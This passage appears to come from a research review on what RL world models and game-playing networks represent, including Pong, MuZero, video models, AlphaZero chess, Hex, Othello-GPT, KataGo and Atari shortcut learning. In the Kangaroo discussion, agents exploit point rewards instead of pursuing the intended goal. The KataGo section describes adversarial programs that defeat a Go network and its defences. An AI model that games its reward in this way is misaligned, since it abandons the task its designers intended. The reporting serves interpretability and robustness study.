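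Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to play well inside a model this poor because the model only has to be accurate near what the agent currently does. The model provides extra practice close to real experience, and new recordings keep correcting it. If so, freezing the model partway through training should hurt the agent. They froze it halfway through the normal training period, three quarters of the way through, and at the end, and let the policies keep learning. The table shows how many points each freeze changed the agent's final Pong score by.

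| Agent | Final score with no freeze | Change if frozen halfway | Change if frozen at three quarters | Change if frozen at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −20.0 | −22.0 | −22.0 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | −4.6 | −6.3 | −9.4 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | −1.8 | −13.6 | −12.2 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | +5.7 | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −27.6 | −8.8 | −0.4 |

The results for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND fit the explanation, but those for Simulus contradict it. STORM's performance fell only when it was frozen before its normal training ended. Freezing DIAMOND earlier also did less harm than freezing it later, which the explanation doesn't predict. Lu and colleagues conclude that constant updating accounts for part of the gap.

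### Giving the ball more weight

If the models lose the ball because it makes up so little of the loss, raising its weight should help. Lu and colleagues used an image-segmentation program to mark the ball in every training frame, and added a term to each model's loss:

L = L_image + λ L_ball + L_other

L_ball = Σₚ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here x is the real frame, x̂ is the model's version of it, and mₚ is 1 for pixels on the ball and 0 elsewhere. L_other covers the losses that don't concern the image, such as reward prediction. Dividing by the number of marked pixels turns the sum into an average over the ball, so the ball's small size no longer reduces its weight in the loss. The maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero when no ball is on the screen.

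When the image loss is an average over 4,096 pixels, a one-pixel ball has a weight of about 0.00024. Setting λ to 0.1 raises this weight about 410-fold. The added term applies only at the ball's true position, so it penalises a missing ball but not a second, false ball elsewhere.

To test the idea, the researchers trained new copies of all five models on the same recorded games, with and without the extra term. They then trained policies on the images that each frozen model generated and measured the policies' scores in real Pong. They did three training runs for each version of a model.

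| Model | Without the ball term | With the ball term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 5.8 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 8.6 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 12.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 11.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |

The ball also behaved better in frames generated by DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. STORM's main fault was not responding to actions, which drawing the ball more accurately doesn't fix.

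These gains support the idea that the ball had too little weight, but they probably overstate the benefit, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of three values of λ for each model using the same scores they report. With λ at 0.01 or 1, DreamerV3 scored −21.0, lower than without the ball term. Simulus improved more from a change in training data than from the ball term, scoring 1.0 without the term when the recordings came from STORM instead of DIAMOND. Lu and colleagues report results only for the ball's region, so we don't know whether extra weight on some other small region would also have helped.

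All the resulting policies still lost on average to an opponent that four of the five original agents could beat easily. The method also requires a person to decide that the ball matters and point to it on the screen, so it doesn't work for a rule such as "the ball speeds up after a hit", which doesn't correspond to any particular pixels.

### When is a world model faithful?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state in general terms what went wrong in a case like this. Let r(s) be the latent state that a model assigns when the game is in state s. If the agent takes action a, the game moves to f(s, a), while the model predicts the next latent state with its own function f̂. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

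- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action. Predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the game run for a step and encoding what happens.
- r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s and s′ are different. No two states of the game may share a latent state.

Without the second condition, a model could pass by assigning the same latent state to everything, since its predictions would always be right. The second condition is much stricter than value equivalence, which lets a model ignore whatever doesn't affect the values. A model can therefore be unfaithful and still be good enough for a single task.

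Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test the first condition with a measure called latent rollout consistency. The model receives the start of an episode and the list of actions, and predicts the latent state H steps later without any observations in between. The measure is the R² between this prediction and the latent state the model computes from the actual observations. They test the second condition with nonlinear probes for the true state.

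They applied both tests to three models on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 redraws the screen and predicts rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values without redrawing the screen. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state. The researchers gave some copies of each model the screen and others the true state.

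The probes located objects well. In most cases, the error for positions and angles was between 0% and 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities it was between 3% and 22%, and consistently higher in the models that learned from pixels. A single frame shows where the cart is but not how fast it is moving, so a model has to infer speed by comparing frames. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control's.

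High reward did not require good prediction. When TD-MPC2 learned the cart task from pixels, its consistency over ten steps was only 29.6%. Supplying the true velocities raised it to 80.8% but hardly changed the reward. LeWM reached 96.7% consistency from pixels but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 for a copy that received the true state. Its predictions were good over ten steps, but swinging up the pole takes much longer. For TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, the researchers suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for errors in the world model, or that training for one task allows shortcuts.

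Probes can miss such errors completely. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a planner for the cart task that used the real simulator as its model and the true state as its latent state, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. A probe could still recover the current state perfectly at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell along with the consistency of its predictions. The consistency test, however, can overstate errors. When the dynamics were exact but the encoding was slightly noisy, small initial errors grew until consistency collapsed, although the reward could stay high.

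DIAMOND may be a real example of a world model that has poor dynamics even though probes can accurately locate objects in it. In Zhang's copy, a linear probe located the Pong ball with an R² of 0.98, but the policy that Lu and colleagues trained inside their own frozen copy lost by almost ten points. The two copies came from different training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What MuZero's model learns

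MuZero is trained without a pixel loss, which would reduce the weight given to the ball, so it should be the model most likely to keep the objects that decide the game. However, the evidence on whether it does is hard to interpret.

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on five games, along with a decoder network that redraws the screen from MuZero's latent state. In Go and Gomoku, the decoder put the stones in the right places. In the Atari games, it reproduced the outlines of most objects, but the ball was missing in Breakout and blurry in Pong, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were unclear. The pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead, especially beyond the five steps it was trained to predict.

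The same agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, which requires information about the ball. The decoder's pictures are therefore weak evidence of what the latent state contains. The decoder learned from pixel errors, so omitting the ball would add little to its loss even if the latent state contained the ball's position. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder's loss less weight in Breakout, most of its pictures were wrong, yet the agent's scores showed no clear trend. A probe for the ball's coordinates, trained on a frozen MuZero without a decoder, would be a better test. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to predict the screen made its model slightly more accurate but had no important effect on its behaviour.

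In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model without pictures, by checking whether it correctly predicts rewards, which it is trained to do. They trained 30 agents each on CartPole and the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. Predictions were almost exact one step ahead but steadily worsened over longer sequences, even for the agent's own way of playing. They were worse still for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

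This limits what the agent can discover by planning. MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves that its policy rates highly, and the model is accurate for those moves. He et al. made the search treat all moves equally and replaced its learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model alone. In CartPole, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the real game, and in Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

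Lu and colleagues' models were also more convincing under their own policies than under other policies. Earlier, He and colleagues had speculated that learning to redraw the screen might help a model generalise when data are scarce. But all five of Lu and colleagues' models learned from images, so learning to redraw the screen isn't enough by itself.

Search can also cancel out some of the errors. Guei and colleagues point out that MuZero judges a move by averaging the values of many predicted positions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates largely offset each other. In Gomoku, the search included illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and continued past the end of the game. The decoded boards became blurry there, but for about ten further steps the values still reflected who had won. The cancelling has limits, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman scores fell once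 the search ran to thousands of simulations per move.

Models that learn to predict outcomes may also drop what the player can't see. In *SkyNet* (2026), probes of a planning agent for a card game decoded the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.75 to 0.85 and the size of the deck with an R² of about 0.71 to 0.77. Linear probes found no hidden information in the baseline agent, though a good player would want some estimate of what the hidden cards are. Training with extra prediction targets produced modest traces of this information. The baseline may still have stored it in a form that linear probes can't detect.

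### Shape, speed and hidden objects in video models

Video generators are a newer type of world model. They learn from far more footage than an Atari agent, so they might learn that objects keep their shape and continue to exist. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using models trained from scratch on simple animations of moving shapes.

A model trained on red balls and blue squares was shown the first frames of a video with a blue ball, and it turned the ball into a square. It likewise turned a red square into a ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. When colour and size conflicted in a similar way, the models kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. Comparisons of every pair of properties showed that the models were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

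Pixel weighting may explain part of this order. Turning a ball into a square of the same width only fills in the corners, about a fifth of the square's area, while changing its colour alters every pixel of the ball. But pixel weighting doesn't explain why velocity ranks below size.

Tests of ball speed suggest that the model copied examples rather than learning a rule. For balls moving steadily at speeds within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012, barely above the measurement error of 0.010. For speeds or sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. In another test, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. When the researchers started a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up to match those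 in training.

Greater variety did help when the test was a new combination of familiar objects. People judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. This resembles the CoinRun result, although here the measure was output quality rather than how recognisable the features were.

Hiding an object is a harder test because the model has to keep representing something that contributes no pixels. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) measures whether a video model's predictions for a hidden region are closer to a scene with a ball behind the cover or to one without it. In a test at 15 frames per second, 40% of predictions were closer to the scene with the ball 0.13 seconds after it disappeared, but only 3% were after 0.67 seconds. For scenes that had never contained a ball, the figure was at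 most 10% over the same period. The model therefore retained some information about the ball at first, but across the tests the ball was gone from the predictions within 0.8 seconds as long as the rest of the frame stayed visible.

Objects can also change while the camera is pointed elsewhere. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 video world models on such changes, and all of them had trouble. The hardest case was an object that changed without moving. When the camera turned back, the object might be in the wrong state or missing, while the room behind it remained sharp. In one comparison, models scored 0.629 for showing the right state when objects had moved and 0.502 when objects had changed in place, although both kinds of object came back into view about equally often.

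Training a model to keep track of hidden objects can help. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which three coloured balls roll behind a screen and should emerge in the same lanes. Google's Gemini Omni Flash produced four balls, some of them in the wrong lanes. PWM-WROP, a model trained to track hidden objects, produced the right three in the right order. In another test, it followed a ball under a cup on a rotating turntable and lifted the correct cup at the end.

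## Do board-game networks use human concepts or their own?

A world model can fail to represent the ball in Pong because it has to find the ball among the pixels. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, doesn't have to find the pieces because its input already specifies which piece is on every square. The open question is whether its network also computes the more abstract concepts that players use, such as king safety or material (the total value of each side's pieces).

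AlphaZero's network, like MuZero's, guides a search with move probabilities and a value, and learns from the moves the search selects and the results of games. It never trains on human games, so if it represents a human concept, it can't have learned that concept by imitating people.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a position. They took some formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for scoring features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They wrote another 116 themselves, including formulas for forks, pins and pawn structure. They then calculated the value of each concept for about 100,000 positions from human games and fitted linear probes to each of the network's 20 blocks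 of layers, at many points during a million training steps.

A block has 16,384 activations, so the probes needed a strong penalty. For concepts that take a range of values, the researchers minimised

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|)

where zₙ is the list of activations for position n and cₙ is the concept's value there. Penalising the absolute size of the weights, where ridge regression penalises their squares, sets most of them to exactly zero. A concept therefore scores well only if a small share of the activations predicts it.

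Probes predicted many concepts well, and better from the network's activations than from the raw board. By the tenth block, after 64,000 training steps, they predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. They also predicted accurately whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Their accuracy at predicting whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move rose from block to block, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead before the search begins. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, represents its own best future moves. In certain positions its output depends on these representations, much as the Sokoban agent's output depends on its planned paths.

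Other concepts scored badly, and a disproportionate number of those involved pawns, such as how many pawns are on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty may partly explain this, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces and the probe can use only a few activations. Stockfish's score for threats has a different problem, because it combines the threats on the board with a programmer's opinion of how much each one matters. A low R² could mean that AlphaZero doesn't compute the threats or that it weighs them differently.

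The scores for threats and for material imbalance were highest in early blocks and dropped sharply in later ones. The network may use these quantities as intermediate steps and then discard them, or recode them so that a linear probe can no longer detect them. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last block would have underestimated what the network computes.

The most informative result came from the probes' mistakes. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of them the probe's score for White was higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Most were probably positions halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange because its search always continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's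 search may stop in the middle, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. The network had learned a quantity close to Stockfish's score but different in positions where AlphaZero's search requires a different evaluation.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value from human concepts, using

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c lists the concepts and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled close to the piece values found in chess books after about 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material became a useful predictor first, and king safety, threats and mobility followed.

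All of this evidence is correlational. Editing the activations would help test whether the network uses these concepts, but they are hard to change one at a time, even on a real board. Suppose a queen is under attack and is also the only piece shielding its king. Moving the queen to safety makes "the queen can be captured" false, but it also makes "in check" true.

A second training run produced very similar probe results, which suggests that these concepts did not appear by luck in the first. But runs with different random starting weights led to different preferences in openings. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, the network strongly favoured one reply in two of four runs and another reply in the other two. Experts consider the replies about equally good, so the choice between them probably had little effect on the reward.

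Good play doesn't require every concept a human would consider basic, either. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents on miniature chess boards. Their agent for a 4-by-5 board drew almost all its games, the correct result under perfect play, but probes found only a weak representation of being in check. Their agent for a 6-by-6 board represented check much better. They attribute the difference to the smaller share of moves that are legal on the 4-by-5 board. However, they used the same kind of sparse probe, so the smaller network may have stored the information in a more spread-out form.

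### What a Hex player encodes and what it plays

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested both the network and the play of a 9-by-9 AlphaZero agent for nine concepts that people teach new players. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and the pieces connect.

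For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards for the probes and compared the results with those from boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way. They also built 100 test positions in which the agent would win if it made the move the concept called for and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the concepts that help a player connect, and probes could find the same concepts in its network.

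The agent did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected these cells less reliably, and the agent made pointless moves in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent isn't penalized for a wasted move when it doesn't change who wins, which fits the theory that agents needn't track distinctions that don't affect their reward.

The agent's play also improved before its probe scores did. The search seems to have found the useful moves first, and the network learned to recognise the patterns later, as it was trained to imitate the search. A probe on the network can therefore miss something that the whole program already does. It might also detect a concept that the program doesn't act on, because the researchers didn't check whether the agent misplayed a concept on the same boards where the network failed to encode it. All their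 winning tests also involved blocking an opponent who was about to win, so a general tendency to block might explain why the agent passed some of them.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

Probes find only what someone has thought to label. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; later published in *PNAS*) therefore used another method to look for concepts in AlphaZero that human chess players might not have.

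They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases some concept, there should be a direction v in activation space along which that line always scores at least as high:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

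z⁺ₜ holds the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ holds those t moves into a rejected one. The method picks the direction whose weights have the smallest total size among those that satisfy the inequality. It reverses the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

This yields many directions, including familiar ideas and ones that fit only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

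The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original collection. "Novel" here means typical of positions from AlphaZero's games, so some humans may already know these concepts.

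Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player had four puzzles per concept at each stage, so the published percentages convert to the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
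| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All the grandmasters improved, but the last player improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles used before and after the training were different and may have differed in difficulty. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the gain could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

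One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Schut and colleagues note that human players also provoke pawns this way, but that the plan to sacrifice the queen may be new. Another concept, using extra space while behind on material, didn't transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

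Some of AlphaZero's concepts are not human ones, though people can learn at least some of these. The study shows less about whether AlphaZero relies on its non-human concepts. When the researchers strengthened the directions for some concepts in the network, it solved more puzzles involving them, but those concepts were textbook themes that people had already labelled.

### Mine and yours in Othello

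AlphaZero's designers label each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than to White or Black, and they turn the board around when Black is to move. This choice affects all these results. Othello-GPT shows what can happen when a network has to learn its own way to represent the pieces.

In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played so far, with no board or colours. It received no reward and was not trained to win.

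The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves was wrong just 0.02% of the time. To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, so they concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

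*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that the labels were the problem. The table gives the best accuracy from any layer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing each square's commonest state at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

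A linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from who owns it and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a weighted sum am + bt + c were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. No such sum exists, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute colour because it can combine m and t nonlinearly.

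The linear probe may have detected almost nothing about disc colour, even though its accuracy was 75%. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of the time.

Ownership suits the task better than colour. A move is legal if it traps a line of "yours" between two of "mine", and this rule is the same on every turn. A network that stored colours would need separate versions of it for Black and White.

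Edits to the activations show that the network uses its stored board state to predict moves. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the output of their nonlinear probe showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, so the network wasn't just recalling positions from training. With the ownership probe, the later researchers needed only to add a direction to the activations. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

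The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, a variable nobody had thought to look for at first. Linear probes find it with an F1 of about 0.97, and editing it changes the predicted moves.

### A board or many local rules?

The edits seem to establish that Othello-GPT has a model of the board. Researchers still dispute how it computes that model and how much else depends on it.

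The first complication is that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. This becomes more common toward the end, when few squares are empty and simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its moves to match in late positions, though, so it probably uses both the board and simpler cues.

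*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a research post from 2024, argues that the network uses many small rules to compute even its representation of the board. One such rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The post also describes a search for neurons that detect the 1,036 patterns that make a move legal in Othello, such as a particular line of discs ending at a particular square. In three of the eight layers, neurons that each deal with a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Removing a typical pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that many neurons contribute to predicting each move.

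Readers of the post replied that a general method could also look like a set of local rules inside a transformer. An ordinary program checks the squares one after another in a loop, but if a network does all the checks at once, only the separate checks are visible. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers to work out the board after up to 60 moves, and it can't reuse the finished boards it worked out for earlier moves, so it may have to guess and correct. The post itself doesn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the local rules.

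In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how the network generalises when it learns a new task. They gave each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If the network bases its labels on the board, it should give both sequences the same label and often give different labels to different boards.

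Learning to predict Othello moves did not make a transformer rely on the board in new tasks. The trained transformer gave matching labels to matching boards 70.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an untrained one. It scored 0.624 on a measure of telling different boards apart, while the untrained one scored 0.843.

Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to group together different boards with the same legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The theory of state abstraction would predict this, since the original training rewarded the network only for predicting legal moves. The edits still show that the trained network uses a board to choose legal moves, but Vafa and colleagues' test shows that a network doesn't automatically build on that board when it learns a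 different task.

Other results suggest that networks learn a more general representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games with different rules. In one pairing, the second game removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. A probe direction learned from ordinary Othello could edit the network's board representation in the other game almost as well as that game's own probe. If a network stored only which moves were legal, the same edit would be unlikely to work under both sets of rules. Unlike Othello-GPT, however, these networks trained on both games, so they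 could benefit from using the same board representation for each.

The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 110,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games once researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Championship games are fewer and less varied than random ones, so we can't tell which difference matters more.

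Even the network trained on random games does not apply the rules exactly, which would mean giving illegal moves zero probability throughout the game. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top prediction, and found that the total rises through the game to 7.1% at move 58.

### Circular groups in Go

A network's version of a concept can work in almost every normal game and still fail in a situation that humans easily understand. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, so players constantly judge which groups are safe. KataGo, an open-source AlphaZero-style program, plays far better than any human, which it couldn't do if it often misjudged whether groups were safe.

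Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it found a weakness. The program lets KataGo build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the program's stones, then gradually surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo keeps treating the group as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the game. The method also works against some other Go programs.

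KataGo therefore judges safety by something other than the human concept, which applies to a loop as much as to any other shape. One conjecture is that the network passes information about a group from each stone to its neighbours, and that this goes wrong when the stones form a circle. Large loops are rare in normal play, so self-play did little to correct the error. A probe for group safety tested only on normal games would probably not have revealed it. Lovering and colleagues cite evidence that another Go program, ELF OpenGo, only partly mastered even an ordinary concept, the ladder, which is a long forced chase that beginners learn to follow.

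KataGo's developers added circular positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. In 2024, researchers tested three defenses: training on constructed examples, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing the network with a vision transformer. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variants of the circular attack.

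## When does an agent rely on a stand-in for the intended object?

KataGo's way of judging groups agrees with the human concept in almost every normal game, so the difference went unnoticed until an opponent exploited loops. Stand-ins are hard to notice because an agent that relies on one can score as well in training as an agent that relies on the intended object.

### The paddle that follows the ball

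In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and this paddle, recorded every ten frames while an agent played at random for 100,000 frames.

The researchers found the problem in an agent whose decisions people can follow. It receives a list of objects and their positions and chooses moves with a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons. In the game state they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

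Nobody can read the policy of an ordinary screen-based agent this way, so the researchers tested both kinds of agent in a version of Pong where the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. Both had easily beaten the opponent in the normal game, but they fell to the level of random play in this version. This weakness was not visible in the saliency maps, which highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that watches the ball and aims past its opponent.

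The researchers easily repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It then scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. An agent can therefore win at Pong without using the opponent as a stand-in. Agents that received extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball didn't depend on the opponent either.

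### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar weaknesses in other Atari games. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting parts of the console's memory while it runs. They tested several kinds of agent on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents had trained only on the normal games, most of them for 200 million frames.

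About 130 people took part in a comparison on 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, then played the variation for 15 minutes. For people and agents alike, the researchers calculated

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the player's score in the normal game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. A change of −100% means that the player did no better than random play.

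People's scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and noticeably in Ms. Pacman, where it changes the maze. Among the agents that learned from the screen, those trained with IMPALA coped best, but even they lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes for IMPALA and two other standard training methods.

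| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: all the bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
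| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Agents that received objects instead of pixels did better. Those that choose moves with a decision tree lost about 20% of their score overall, and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the agents that received objects, but most changes to how a game works still cut their scores heavily.

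### Does a lower score prove a stand-in?

Blüml and colleagues accept that an agent that scores lower when a game is made harder might only be bad at adapting. But they argue that if its score drops when the game is made easier, it had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. A change that makes a game easier for people can still make the screen unfamiliar to a network trained on only one game, so the scores in the table probably have several causes.

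The Breakout agents receive greyscale images, in which a red ball has a different brightness from the usual ball, so the filters that normally detect the ball may not respond to it. An agent that can't see the ball will lose whether or not it relied on a stand-in.

The Kangaroo scores may have nothing to do with perception. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the Pong researchers found that agents tend to learn to do that instead. Without monkeys, such an agent can't use the strategy it learned. The fault lies with the reward, because the agent learned the behavior that earned the most points.

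Pong gives the best evidence that an agent relies on a stand-in. When the opponent's paddle stands still, every object on the screen looks normal, and only the relation between that paddle and the ball has changed. Freezing the opponent is therefore a better test for a screen-based agent than hiding it, since a screen with one paddle is itself unfamiliar. The decision tree also shows the comparison between the paddles directly. A further test for the screen-based agents would be to hold the opponent's paddle at different heights and check whether the agent's paddle moves to match.

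The IMPALA agents lost only about three points when the opponent stood still, so they seem to have relied on the opponent much less than the other agents, although the correlation was there for them too. They were also weaker players in normal Pong.

The agents that received objects as input had the position of every object, whatever its colour, so their remaining losses can't come from failing to detect one. Those losses could come from stand-ins, or from combinations of positions that never occurred in training.

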